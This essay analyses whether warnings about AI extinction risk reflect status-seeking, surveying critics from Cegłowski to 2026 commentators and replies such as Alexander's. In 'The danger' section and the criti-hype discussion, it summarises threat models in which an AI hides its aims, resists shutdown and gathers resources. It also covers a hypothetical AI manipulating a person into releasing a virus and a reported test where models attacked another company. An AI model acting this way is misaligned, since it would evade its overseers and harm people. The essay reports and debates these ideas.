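# Is Concern About AI Risk a Form of Status-Seeking in Silicon Valley?

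## What the claim says and whom it is about

The status explanation of concern about AI risk is the claim that people warn of an AI catastrophe largely because doing so raises their standing or their importance. Status here means standing in the eyes of others, which brings deference, attention and influence. The claim is about why people give these warnings, which is a separate question from whether the danger is real, since someone who warns out of vanity can still be right.

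### The danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The worry about AI mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning future systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work. The usual argument goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and has several steps. A machine can become very capable without acquiring decent goals. Its training may leave it with a goal that nobody intended. Whatever that goal is, the machine will pursue it better if nobody switches it off, so it has reason to gather resources and to hide its aims until resistance no longer matters. And a system that can improve itself might become uncontrollable before its makers can react. Richard Seymour sets out most of these steps in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) in order to reject them. He thinks a language model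 has no more goals than a thermostat, and that the argument's proponents mistake a convenient way of describing the machine for a real cause inside it.

Warnings that AI could kill all eight billion people include few details about how it would happen. When reporters for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asked for details, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a system that tricks a human into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answered that the sequence, temperature and environment would all have to be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Because listeners can check so little of the warning,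 they judge it partly by who gives it and why.

### The people

Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place in two overlapping communities. The rationalists are an online and Bay Area community around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better using probability theory. Their best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was at first hopeful about superintelligence but became deeply pessimistic about it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) traces the movement's path from funding mosquito nets to longtermism, the view that people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. On this view, if extinction would prevent quadrillions of future lives, even a small chance of it matters more than almost anything else. According to Farrell, rationalists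 and longtermists founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley that they had to act. Some who later left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risk more seriously.

Other people came to worry about AI risk through academic research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both began speaking publicly about it in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, many of whom put the chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome at one in ten or more.

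The claim is also about people inside the AI companies, from junior staff to chief executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and about the donors who fund AI safety (research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems). Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?* names two of the largest backers of effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire until his exchange collapsed in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to a count that Müller and Spielkamp cite in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*.

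"Silicon Valley elite" fits the donors and the chief executives. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings at around a trillion dollars, and governments take their leaders' calls. The label fits the staff less well. Some hold equity worth millions, but few decide what their company does. Farrell also distinguishes founders, whose next funding round may depend on not understanding criticism, from ordinary engineers and writers, who face fewer such temptations. Hinton and Bengio have enormous prestige, but they earned it in universities. Most people who post on LessWrong have little money or power.

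Critics sometimes use "elite" more loosely. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the complaint that AI safety draws mainly on highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds and a few prestigious universities. That description covers far more of the people in question, but it also covers much of the technology industry.

Many of the richest and most powerful technologists dismiss the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs his own AI company, says he isn't worried. People can have high status in Silicon Valley without fearing extinction, so if the fear does confer status, it does so in particular circles.

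### Two versions

On the insider-marker version of the claim, expressing concern about AI risk shows that a person belongs to an admired group. One example is "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that everyone in the tech world and its adjacent communities has a different one. A newcomer at a Bay Area dinner who can give a figure, and say what would change it, shows that she has read the right things, whether the figure is five per cent or fifty. Singal only reports the habit. The status reading is an inference from it, and a weak one on its own, because every trade has jargon that distinguishes members from outsiders.

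In the heroic-role version of the claim, concern about AI risk makes the speaker's own work look decisive for human history. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation set off the arguments of September 2026, gave an example without meaning to support the theory. He told WIRED that his colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", the period in which Anthropic and its competitors "decide the fate of humanity" (quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Anyone who believes that and works there would see their own job as extraordinarily important. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes a "myth of super-smart men" whose special genius supposedly makes their product so dangerous. But such remarks don't establish vanity, because they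 would also be natural if the speakers were right and really were building a machine that might end the species, which would make them important whether they enjoyed it or not.

The two versions need different audiences. A badge works only on people who recognise it, whereas someone can enjoy a heroic role alone, or play it before a public that has never heard of LessWrong. A person can also fit one version but not the other. A writer who thinks that doom is certain and that nothing anyone does will help still sounds like an insider, but his view leaves him no heroic role.

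Critics sometimes aim the charge at warnings about risks other than extinction. When Huang complained in April 2026 that chief executives "adopt a God complex", he was referring to predictions of mass job losses, according to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026).

### Other explanations, and a different complaint

The status explanation is easy to confuse with the commercial explanation, on which the warnings serve to sell products, raise money or shape regulation. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, describes the warnings as implying that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can presumably handle work email. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction may steer regulators towards rules that only large firms can afford to follow. On the commercial explanation the company benefits,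 whereas on the status explanation the benefit goes to the person giving the warning, who may have no shares and no employer.

Commercial and status motives sometimes overlap. Bristow and colleagues note that extinction talk helps companies recruit by "sounding important and prestigious", a commercial gain that comes through status. The two motives can also conflict. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that public warnings are terrible marketing for the AI companies, because they invite hearings and pauses just when the firms need growth to justify their valuations. But the article adds that speaking out can be good marketing for the whistleblowers, who may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. If that is right, showing that the warnings hurt the companies doesn't show that the individuals aren't seeking attention.

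A separate complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, blame longtermist reasoning, in which even a one per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by near-endless future generations, outweighs any present injury. This objection is about where attention and money go, so it does not depend on the motives of the people giving the warnings. It would fail if the two causes turned out not to compete. Bristow and colleagues record that some in AI safety have in turn dismissed the distraction complaint as merely an argument about status.

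The simplest alternative explanation is sincere belief, meaning that people voice the concern because they think the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people want), backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 per cent.

Even a sincere belief can come from conformity, meaning that people adopt it because those around them hold it. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, says roughly this in an interview quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He calls effective altruism the dominant culture of the AI labs and a "doomsday cult" that has taken over researchers' minds. Unlike someone who uses the belief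 as an insider marker, a conformist may gain no admiration from it, since agreeing brings little admiration in an office where everyone already agrees.

All of this can be true of one person. A graduate might read LessWrong at university, make friends there and come to think that the arguments are sound. She might then join an AI company, receive shares in it, and find that strangers at parties want her opinion on AI risk. Her beliefs, friendships, money and status would all encourage her concern, and she could not say how much each contributes. Critics allow for such mixtures. Seymour says the warnings amount to a claim that the speakers' own work is maximally important, but he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio thinks the warnings can be advertising even if the risks are real.

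According to the status explanation, concern about AI risk is largely status-seeking. Finding that a worried person enjoys attention does little to settle whether this is true. It is more useful to ask whether she would still voice the worry if doing so didn't raise her standing, or lowered it.

### How strong a claim

People who make the charge often leave unclear whether they mean it as an accusation. The strongest version of the claim is that people consciously seek status, warning about AI risk because they know it makes them look important. If so, they should sound less worried among friends than in public, and the evidence to look for is private letters, internal messages and the testimony of colleagues. Coxon instead describes executives who sound measured in the press and frightened in private. He is only one witness and has a stake in the question, but his account is not what we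 would expect if the executives were pretending.

A subtler claim is that people seek status without knowing it. Private letters are little help in testing this, because someone who has fooled himself will write to his friends exactly as he speaks in public, and will pass any test of honesty. It could help to check whether the concern rises and falls with its rewards. Researchers can vary who is listening, or compare people who benefit from the concern with similar people who don't. Ball's remark that the technologists "now seem to believe this myth themselves" is a claim about their psychology, which no reading of their essays could establish.

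The most modest claim is that warning about AI risk raises the speaker's status, whether or not anyone intends it. Serazio makes the same claim about sales when he calls the warnings part of the pitch, "intentional or not". A researcher could test the claim about status by measuring who gains invitations, funding and deference after issuing a warning, and who loses them. Because the test doesn't measure motives, a positive result would be little evidence of why people warn. Surgeons gain respect by operating, but that doesn't show that they operate for the respect. The effect could still shape the public debate by influencing whose warnings are heard.

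People arguing about AI easily confuse these claims. For example, a critic shows that warning about AI risk brings attention, which is often true, and the audience concludes that the person warning wanted it.

### September 2026

These were mostly quarrels among specialists until Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put their reach at 100 million people. Coxon had anticipated the accusation, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported two days later that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their own warnings. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, and Altman joined the call.

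That changed the stakes of the question of motive, because the people issuing the warning now included the heads of the companies, and they were asking for something that would affect investors, rival firms and governments. President Trump rejected calls for more regulation. Commentators, including Marx (2026), offered a commercial explanation for the warnings. Zeteo published Marx's essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, as a reply to one by Nate Soares, who with Yudkowsky wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Huang told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who gave them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but he admitted in the same interview that he did not know what their motives were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia sells the chips that the AI companies train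 their systems on, so anyone who argues from motive can apply the same argument to him.

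## The critics' arguments, from 2016 to the autumn of 2026

For at least ten years, critics have attributed the fear of AI to the character of the people who feel it. Huang came late to this argument, and some of the early critics said more about status than most of those who joined in 2026.

### Cegłowski's outside argument

One of the fullest versions of the critics' argument is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. He first argued that the case for the danger was full of unwarranted assumptions. For example, he said that intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since even Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into its carrier. He then made what he called the outside argument, for people who still found the case persuasive.

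Cegłowski wanted his audience to look from the outside at people who worry about superintelligence. If strangers in robes came to your door and said a UFO would arrive in two years, you could take the inside view and question them about their reasons, and after an hour you might believe them. Or you could take the outside view and conclude that they belong to a cult because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, however good their reasons sound.

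His argument has three premises. Very clever people can make a persuasive case for something false, so a persuasive case is weak evidence. A belief that makes its holders grandiose deserves extra suspicion. Worry about superintelligence makes its holders grandiose. He concludes that we should hesitate to accept that worry, even if we can't find the mistake in the reasoning.

Most of his evidence is for the last premise, and it supports the heroic-role version of the status explanation. He quoted Bostrom's description of future happiness as teardrops of joy that would refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. By the longtermist arithmetic, AI research then matters more than malaria or war. He described, under the heading of megalomania, people who expect a machine to take over the world and conclude that intelligent people should do it first. He also complained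 of a "comic-book ethics" in which a few lone heroes save everyone by clever thinking, and said it leaves the industry full of rich men who think they are Batman.

Another passage supports the insider-marker version. Cegłowski said that among enthusiasts, "the more outlandish your ideas, the more credibility it gives you", because a strange conclusion shows that you had the courage to follow the reasoning. Outsiders who hear the same conclusion will probably think less of you, so willingness to state it is a good way to tell members from outsiders.

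This mechanism is real and can be tested, but Cegłowski offered only examples. One was Ray Kurzweil, who believes he will never die and had a job at Google. Kurzweil is famous for looking forward to superintelligent machines, so his success is better evidence that enthusiasm is rewarded than that fear is. Another was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator and had set teams to work on reinventing cities. Cegłowski thought that believers like Altman had begun to imitate the superintelligent machine they imagined, practising the skills that Bostrom said it would need, such as strategy and social manipulation.

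The talk is about what "sincerely believing this stuff" does to a person. If the belief comes first and makes people grandiose, then grandiosity is an effect of the concern, whereas the status explanation requires the wish for importance to be one of its causes. Only the passage about credibility describes a reward that could draw people in.

The best reply comes from the talk's own opening. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. To an outsider they would have looked bad, as a small group of brilliant people in a remote compound who were convinced that the fate of the world might depend on their calculations. Cegłowski calls their worry legitimate, and he thinks they were right to be reassured because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions, which is an argument from the inside view. He could answer that the physicists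 could calculate the risk, whereas people who worry about AI reason from first principles about machines that nobody can experiment on. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2016, because there are now capable systems to test.

Expressing fear of AI has also become a weaker signal of status. In 2016 it seemed eccentric to most people, but by the autumn of 2026, Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) listed Bernie Sanders, Barack Obama and Steve Bannon among those warning about AI. A worry that all three voice doesn't distinguish anyone as a Silicon Valley insider, although an unusually high p(doom) still might.

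### Clever people and cleverness

The writer Venkatesh Rao located the vanity earlier, in how people come to hold the belief. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), a series of tweets, he observed that the people who most believe in artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people in every area, also tend to think that they are the smartest people around. "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods," he wrote. He argued that people who are very good at something overrate its importance, and that believers in superintelligence are very good at thinking and live in a society that has rewarded them for it. In his account, they therefore imagine the future as a contest that the greatest thinker will win, and fear that a machine will win it instead.

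Rao, who is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams, compared the fear to his worrying that somebody would discover "the ultimate world-destroying 2x2". He thought that intelligence, like strength, cunning and beauty, tempts people into this kind of conceit, while most talents don't.

Rao's argument is close to the heroic-role version, except that it needs no audience, since the thinkers he describes flatter themselves and could do so alone and with complete sincerity. He draws on having followed the debate for about fifteen years, and remarks that people with record-breaking IQs often lead unimpressive lives. Philip Ball gives a historical example in Prospect. Some early AI researchers took the ability to play chess as a good sign of human-like intelligence, and Ball thinks we can learn a lot about them from this choice.

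Nobody has counted how many believers in AI risk, or how many sceptics, think they are the smartest people around, and there is no obvious reason to expect LeCun or Huang to be more modest than Hinton. Pride in one's intelligence could also make someone less likely to fear AI, because a person who has built their life on being clever might much prefer to believe that no machine will ever match them.

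The more important reply is that intelligence may be as powerful as clever people think. Humans decide the fate of lions and gorillas, even though both are stronger than we are. Rao's side can answer that one clever person achieves little without a civilisation. Cegłowski made that point with the castaways of *Gilligan's Island*, who couldn't build a boat even with a brilliant professor among them. But software can be copied, and a thousand cooperating copies of a capable system would be more like a large company than a castaway. Whether that would be enough to threaten everyone depends on what the machines can do, and facts about Rao's acquaintances can't establish that.

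### Who gains from the warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Technology executives and hundreds of people who described themselves as AI scientists signed it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark why people who were building AI were also raising the alarm about it, comparing them to Dr Frankenstein holding the pitchfork.

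Calo saw two possible reasons. AI companies can talk about a distant threat at little expense, whereas dealing with bias, surveillance or lost jobs would take staff and money. And people who persuade the public that AI could end the human race also make their own work seem very important. He concluded that the talk "elevates the status of the people closest to AI" and encourages rules that would place little burden on them.

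That is the most modest form of the heroic-role version, a claim about what the warning does for the speaker. Calo knew many of the signatories, counted some as mentors, and thought most of them were genuinely afraid, though he also accused them of "pretending", which is hard to reconcile with that. His evidence is mainly commercial. Altman had signed the statement and had also said that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome, and technology companies had been laying off members of their privacy and ethics teams. Calo had no evidence of a gain in status, except that it is easy to imagine.

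The list of signatories partly rebuts Calo's argument, because it included a member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice, whose standing doesn't rise when AI looks more important. One reader commented under the essay that perhaps the signatories say it because they think it's true. The same reader pointed out that if companies stopped developing AI, they would also avoid the other harms on Calo's list, which would be an odd result if the aim were to distract people from those harms.

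Other critics described the history behind the heroic role. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connected the ambition to build superhuman AI with a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and traced them back to twentieth-century eugenics. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, treated promises of paradise and predictions of doom as two versions of the same view. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) described technology billionaires who hope to transcend ordinary human limits through space colonies and superintelligent machines. These works cover much more than status, and where an idea came from is weak evidence of why someone holds it now. A graduate student who meets the argument for AI risk in a seminar may know nothing about eugenics or space colonies, and would have to judge the argument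 on its merits in any case.

In another version of the argument, warnings about AI flatter the speakers by making them seem indispensable. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This description fits a company that says it must build dangerous machines because its rivals would build them worse, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for builders with good intentions.

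### Huang's two remarks

Huang's "God complex" remark was about job losses, so it doesn't clearly apply to warnings of extinction. He made it on a podcast from a Washington think tank and, according to The National, was complaining about a forecast that AI would wipe out half of the jobs for new graduates. He didn't name Amodei, who had made a forecast of that kind. He said such comments come from "people who are like me, CEOs", who get the job and then believe they know everything. He also disputed the forecast itself, arguing that AI had created more than half a million jobs.

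The remark also reverses the status explanation, which holds that executives make alarming forecasts to gain status. In Huang's account, high status makes executives overconfident, and overconfidence makes them careless forecasters. He included himself among those at risk of a God complex, so his argument gives equal reason to doubt his own forecast in September that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030.

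His September charge of "ulterior reasons" was an inference from the fact that the warnings made no sense to him. In the same interview, as Hong reports, he also guessed at the motive, saying that the AI companies were asking for an escape from existing laws, not for more laws. That motive would be commercial and unrelated to status.

Huang's argument by elimination works only if every other explanation fails, and he hadn't dealt with sincere belief. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, finds it stupid to build a machine that you think might kill everyone, but can think of two reasons someone would. The builder may expect somebody else to do it if he doesn't, or he may hope that the machine will make him immortal if it doesn't kill him. Either reason would explain the behaviour that puzzled Huang. Huang's guess about the law also fits badly with what Amodei was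 asking for at the time, which included independent safety evaluators inside the AI companies.

### The charge of self-flattery

Coxon's resignation brought a rush of criticism. Salon made the status argument in one sentence, calling it "self-flattery" to think that Anthropic or OpenAI could develop a model able to end humanity. It assumed that language models don't think or hold beliefs, but calculate probabilities and choose a likely answer. On this view, anyone who says that such a program might exterminate us is crediting its makers with powers they don't have, and makers who say so are flattering themselves.

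But the argument works only if the danger is unreal. If a future model could do such damage, saying so would be an unwelcome forecast rather than vanity. Salon also offers some independent evidence of motive, though both examples concern sales. Anthropic's warning about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model came in a post promoting the company's new security measures, and Altman warned energy utilities of an AI attack on the grid while offering them OpenAI's products.

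Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* is more explicit about the heroic role, suggesting that besides the marketing there is "probably" some "ego gratification" in believing that one's work decides the fate of humanity. It illustrates this with a mock forecast that gives blogs a two per cent chance of bringing the planets into alignment within a decade, and advises readers to invest in blogs. Its evidence is that, apart from Coxon, nearly everyone in the industry who predicts doom keeps working there. In Defector's view, these people want the public to accept that AI is coming and to discuss only how, and they don't want it stopped or even slowed.

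Smith's first reason answers part of this, since people who expect a rival to build the machine anyway may stay to build it more carefully. Amodei and Altman also called for a slowdown that September. But a researcher who stays keeps the salary, the interesting work and the sense that humanity's fate depends on him. The belief that someone worse would take his place is therefore very convenient for him, though it may still be true.

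Ball sees less difference between "boosters" and "doomers" than one might suppose, because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. If he is right, the heroic-role version would explain why people in AI exaggerate what they are building, but not why some of them choose to say that it may kill everyone. An engineer who wants to feel important can announce that he is about to cure cancer, which makes his work just as momentous and is much less likely to bring political scrutiny. A defender of the status explanation therefore has to say why the engineer would warn of danger instead. Perhaps optimism looks naive in the circles whose respect he wants, or perhaps danger is more glamorous than medicine. The critics of autumn 2026 mostly moved from "this makes them sound powerful" to "this is why they say it" without explaining that choice.

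Ball's own evidence is mostly about deference, which is one benefit of status. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could answer only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball sets this beside a complaint from Bender, a linguist, about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Broadcasters treat people who build AI as the authorities on it, whether they promise wonders or disaster, and hear critics from other fields, if at all, as token sceptics. Coxon is a better example than Hinton, who has a Nobel prize and would get deference whatever he said. Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher who became known around the world within days after repeating warnings that others had made for years. So a warning can raise someone's standing, but how often it does is unclear, because newspapers don't cover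 the researchers whose warnings nobody noticed.

### Criti-hype and the sales pitch

In an essay in Jacobin, Richard Seymour argues that insiders' warnings about AI promote the technology they seem to attack. He calls this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. In Seymour's view, a language model has no goals of its own, so insiders who warn that it might escape control credit it with powers it lacks and make its makers look more important. He argues that the same warning serves to justify building faster, on the grounds that careless people would get there first if conscientious ones held back.

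Jacobin's summary is that the insiders' work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". This combines the two explanations that the debate tends to mix. The claim of importance is the heroic-role explanation and the claim about investment is the commercial one, but a listener could accept either and reject the other.

Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, gives two of his examples. In one, OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Seymour says that engineers had connected the models to tools and relaxed the safety restrictions, so the programs did what people had set them up to do. He adds that the story of an escape only made them look more powerful. He is right that the attack can be explained without a machine deciding to rebel. But such tests are meant to show what a system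 will do when restrictions are weak, and an attack on an outside company is worrying whether or not the system had anything that should be called a goal.

The other example is OpenAI's announcement that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. Seymour objects that the agents built on the work of two mathematicians, that the result hadn't been peer reviewed, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still counted the problem as unsolved. If he is right, OpenAI was exaggerating, but it did so without mentioning extinction, so a company evidently doesn't need to frighten people to look powerful.

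Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, takes the commercial argument further. He argues that AI is extremely expensive to develop and its business model is still speculative, so investors need to believe that it will be the most powerful technology ever made, and talk of extinction helps persuade them. He also points out that an open letter in March 2023 contained much the same warnings, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed. But the investment also followed many other developments, including products that people wanted to use.

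Smith replies with a parody in which a salesman offers you a microwave that will cook your food perfectly, paralyse your family so that they can never work again, and perhaps destroy the human race, with a probability between 2 and 25 per cent. Such a pitch would put buyers off. Serazio's own research fits this objection better than it fits his thesis. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear of extinction sold the product, the companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Serazio could answer that the warnings are aimed at investors, who can buy shares in a company without using its product.

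Many of the season's other critics left status out. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something. Blast's *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* argues that a deliberately vague risk attracts investors and lets the biggest companies write the rules. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and weapons while executives get rich. None of these arguments depends on whether people who warn about AI want to be admired.

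Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* also makes the comparison with religion, describing the industry's idea of AI safety as the property of a small group with a devotion "resembling religion". Cegłowski had made the same comparison ten years earlier, saying that believers imagine building something with all the attributes of God and, as in any religion, urgently need money. The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci had already linked apocalyptic writing about AI to prestige. On its own, though, the comparison suggests sincere belief or conformity rather than status-seeking. People in a devout village mostly go to church because they believe or because their neighbours go, and few are admired for it.

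### How often people make the argument

Magazine essays are a poor guide to how common the status argument is, because critics interested in motive choose to write about it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a better indication. It covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI and the chain of premises behind them, and two people checked a sample. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. The researchers then grouped the chains that relied on the same causal story.

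They found 38 such stories on the optimistic side of the existential-risk debate. One of them attributes the talk of existential risk to status, and it rests on a single chain from one speaker. By comparison, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and twelve on the pessimistic side argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. Four speakers argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out more concrete problems, which is closer to the commercial and distraction arguments.

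The lone status argument also differs from Cegłowski's and Calo's because it is about men who fear losing status to machines, rather than men who hope to gain it by warning about them. According to this argument, prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people in the room, and they want to suppress a smarter machine because it would threaten their standing and their sense of who they are.

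The two arguments lead to different expectations. Someone who gains importance from AI should want it to be powerful and want to be near it, while someone who fears being replaced by it should want it stopped. The first could describe an executive who warns about his own product, and the second an ageing scientist who calls for a ban. A critic who can choose whichever argument fits the person can explain every warning by status, so no warning could count as evidence against the critic's view.

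Both sides made arguments about motives. Six guests said that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety, an explanation that includes researchers ignoring the risks because they find them unsettling. So more guests on this podcast gave psychological reasons for a lack of worry than attributed worry to status-seeking.

The count is limited to one programme, whose guests are talking to a courteous host and may not want to call their colleagues vain. The episodes also end six months before Coxon resigned. Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasons people gave aloud, not why they gave them, so the count cannot show whether the status explanation is true. It does suggest that the argument is uncommon when people discuss AI risk at length. About two-thirds of their underlying disputes about existential risk concern what will happen or what would cause it.

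### Alexander's reply

The best-known defender of the people accused is Scott Alexander, a blogger with roots in the rationalist community, who answered the critics on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He called three accusations clearly false: that the companies are hyping their products, that they are distracting people from present harms, and that they want regulations that would shut out competitors. He didn't address status, so it is unclear how much of his reply applies to the accusation of status-seeking.

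His first point is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those who have them. He cites the survey of mostly academic researchers mentioned earlier. This is a strong objection to the commercial explanation, because a professor with no product can't be advertising one. It is a weaker objection to the status explanation, because professors care about their standing at least as much as other people do, and one who warns of extinction will reach audiences that a paper on neural networks never would. But filling in a questionnaire impresses hardly anybody, and many of those who answered presumably don't belong to Bay Area social circles where giving an estimate would impress people. To that extent, the point also counts against status-seeking. It doesn't rule out conformity, since academics can pick up a worry from each other.

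Second, the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei, for example, was already debating the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology. He had no company whose share price he could protect and no powerful position that he could invent a danger to match, which rules out one form of the heroic-role version. The insider-marker version survives, because Amodei was talking to other people who cared about AI safety, the group in which, according to Cegłowski, strange ideas earned credibility. Any reward he was seeking then must have been one that a small group of enthusiasts could give.

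Alexander's third point is that if these were corporate plots, they would be incredibly dumb ones, as Smith's microwave salesman illustrates. This gives reason to doubt the commercial explanation, but it does little to weaken the status explanation, since whistleblowers, as noted earlier, may gain from warnings that hurt the companies. To use the point against status-seeking, a critic would have to show that warning about AI is a bad way for an individual to gain respect, which depends on whose respect the individual wants.

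## How status-seeking works and what it would predict

Whether a person earns respect by warning about AI depends on who hears the warning and what they admire. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied how people gain respect and when observers can trust what people display. Their theories are not about AI, but we can use them to predict what we should see if status-seeking motivates the concern, and if it doesn't.

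### Prestige and dominance

People reach high rank mainly through dominance or prestige. A dominant person threatens to hurt others, who give way out of fear. A prestigious person shows knowledge or skill, and others defer because they admire it. Melting Asphalt's *Social Status* adds that people avoid those who dominate them but seek out those they admire.

It is harder to explain why people defer to others freely than why they submit to threats. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) proposes that they do it to learn. On this account, natural selection favoured people who could identify the most successful members of a group and copy them. Copying works best at close range, so learners came to flatter and defer to the people they had chosen in return for time in their company.

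But learners often can't tell who is skilled, since even an excellent hunter may come home empty-handed through bad luck. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence for the theory, describes how novices can take a short cut by looking at whom everyone else watches and copies. Henrich and Gil-White also expected people to follow prestigious individuals on matters outside their expertise.

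Both habits would help a person who warns about AI. A listener who can't assess the argument can still see that reporters quote the speaker and that other researchers defer to him. Jiménez and Mesoudi found the evidence that prestige goes with real skill inconclusive, so it is uncertain how good a guide these signs are. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one team found no link between a man's prestige and his knowledge of medicinal plants. Another found that good hunters got more respect, but no more influence at village meetings. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, the men with the best reputations as hunters shot straighter, drew a bow harder and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Listeners have no comparable way to test a person's skill at forecasting extinction.

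The status explanation is mostly about prestige, since a researcher who announces a p(doom) can't force anyone to do anything. Chief executives are harder to classify, because people may defer to them partly out of fear when they say their company's product might kill everyone and keep building it.

### How much people want status

The desire for respect seems to be strong and widespread. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed research from psychology, economics, anthropology and public health, and concluded that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them. People also watch their standing closely, prefer settings where it is higher, and react strongly when somebody threatens it. The review found these patterns across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. Other psychologists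 disagree, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out.

The review supports one premise of the status explanation, but a motive everyone shares can't explain why some people fear AI and others don't. Huang, LeCun and Hinton presumably all like to be respected. To explain Hinton's worry by status, a critic has to show that Hinton gets a reward for it that LeCun would not get, or that Hinton cares more about the reward.

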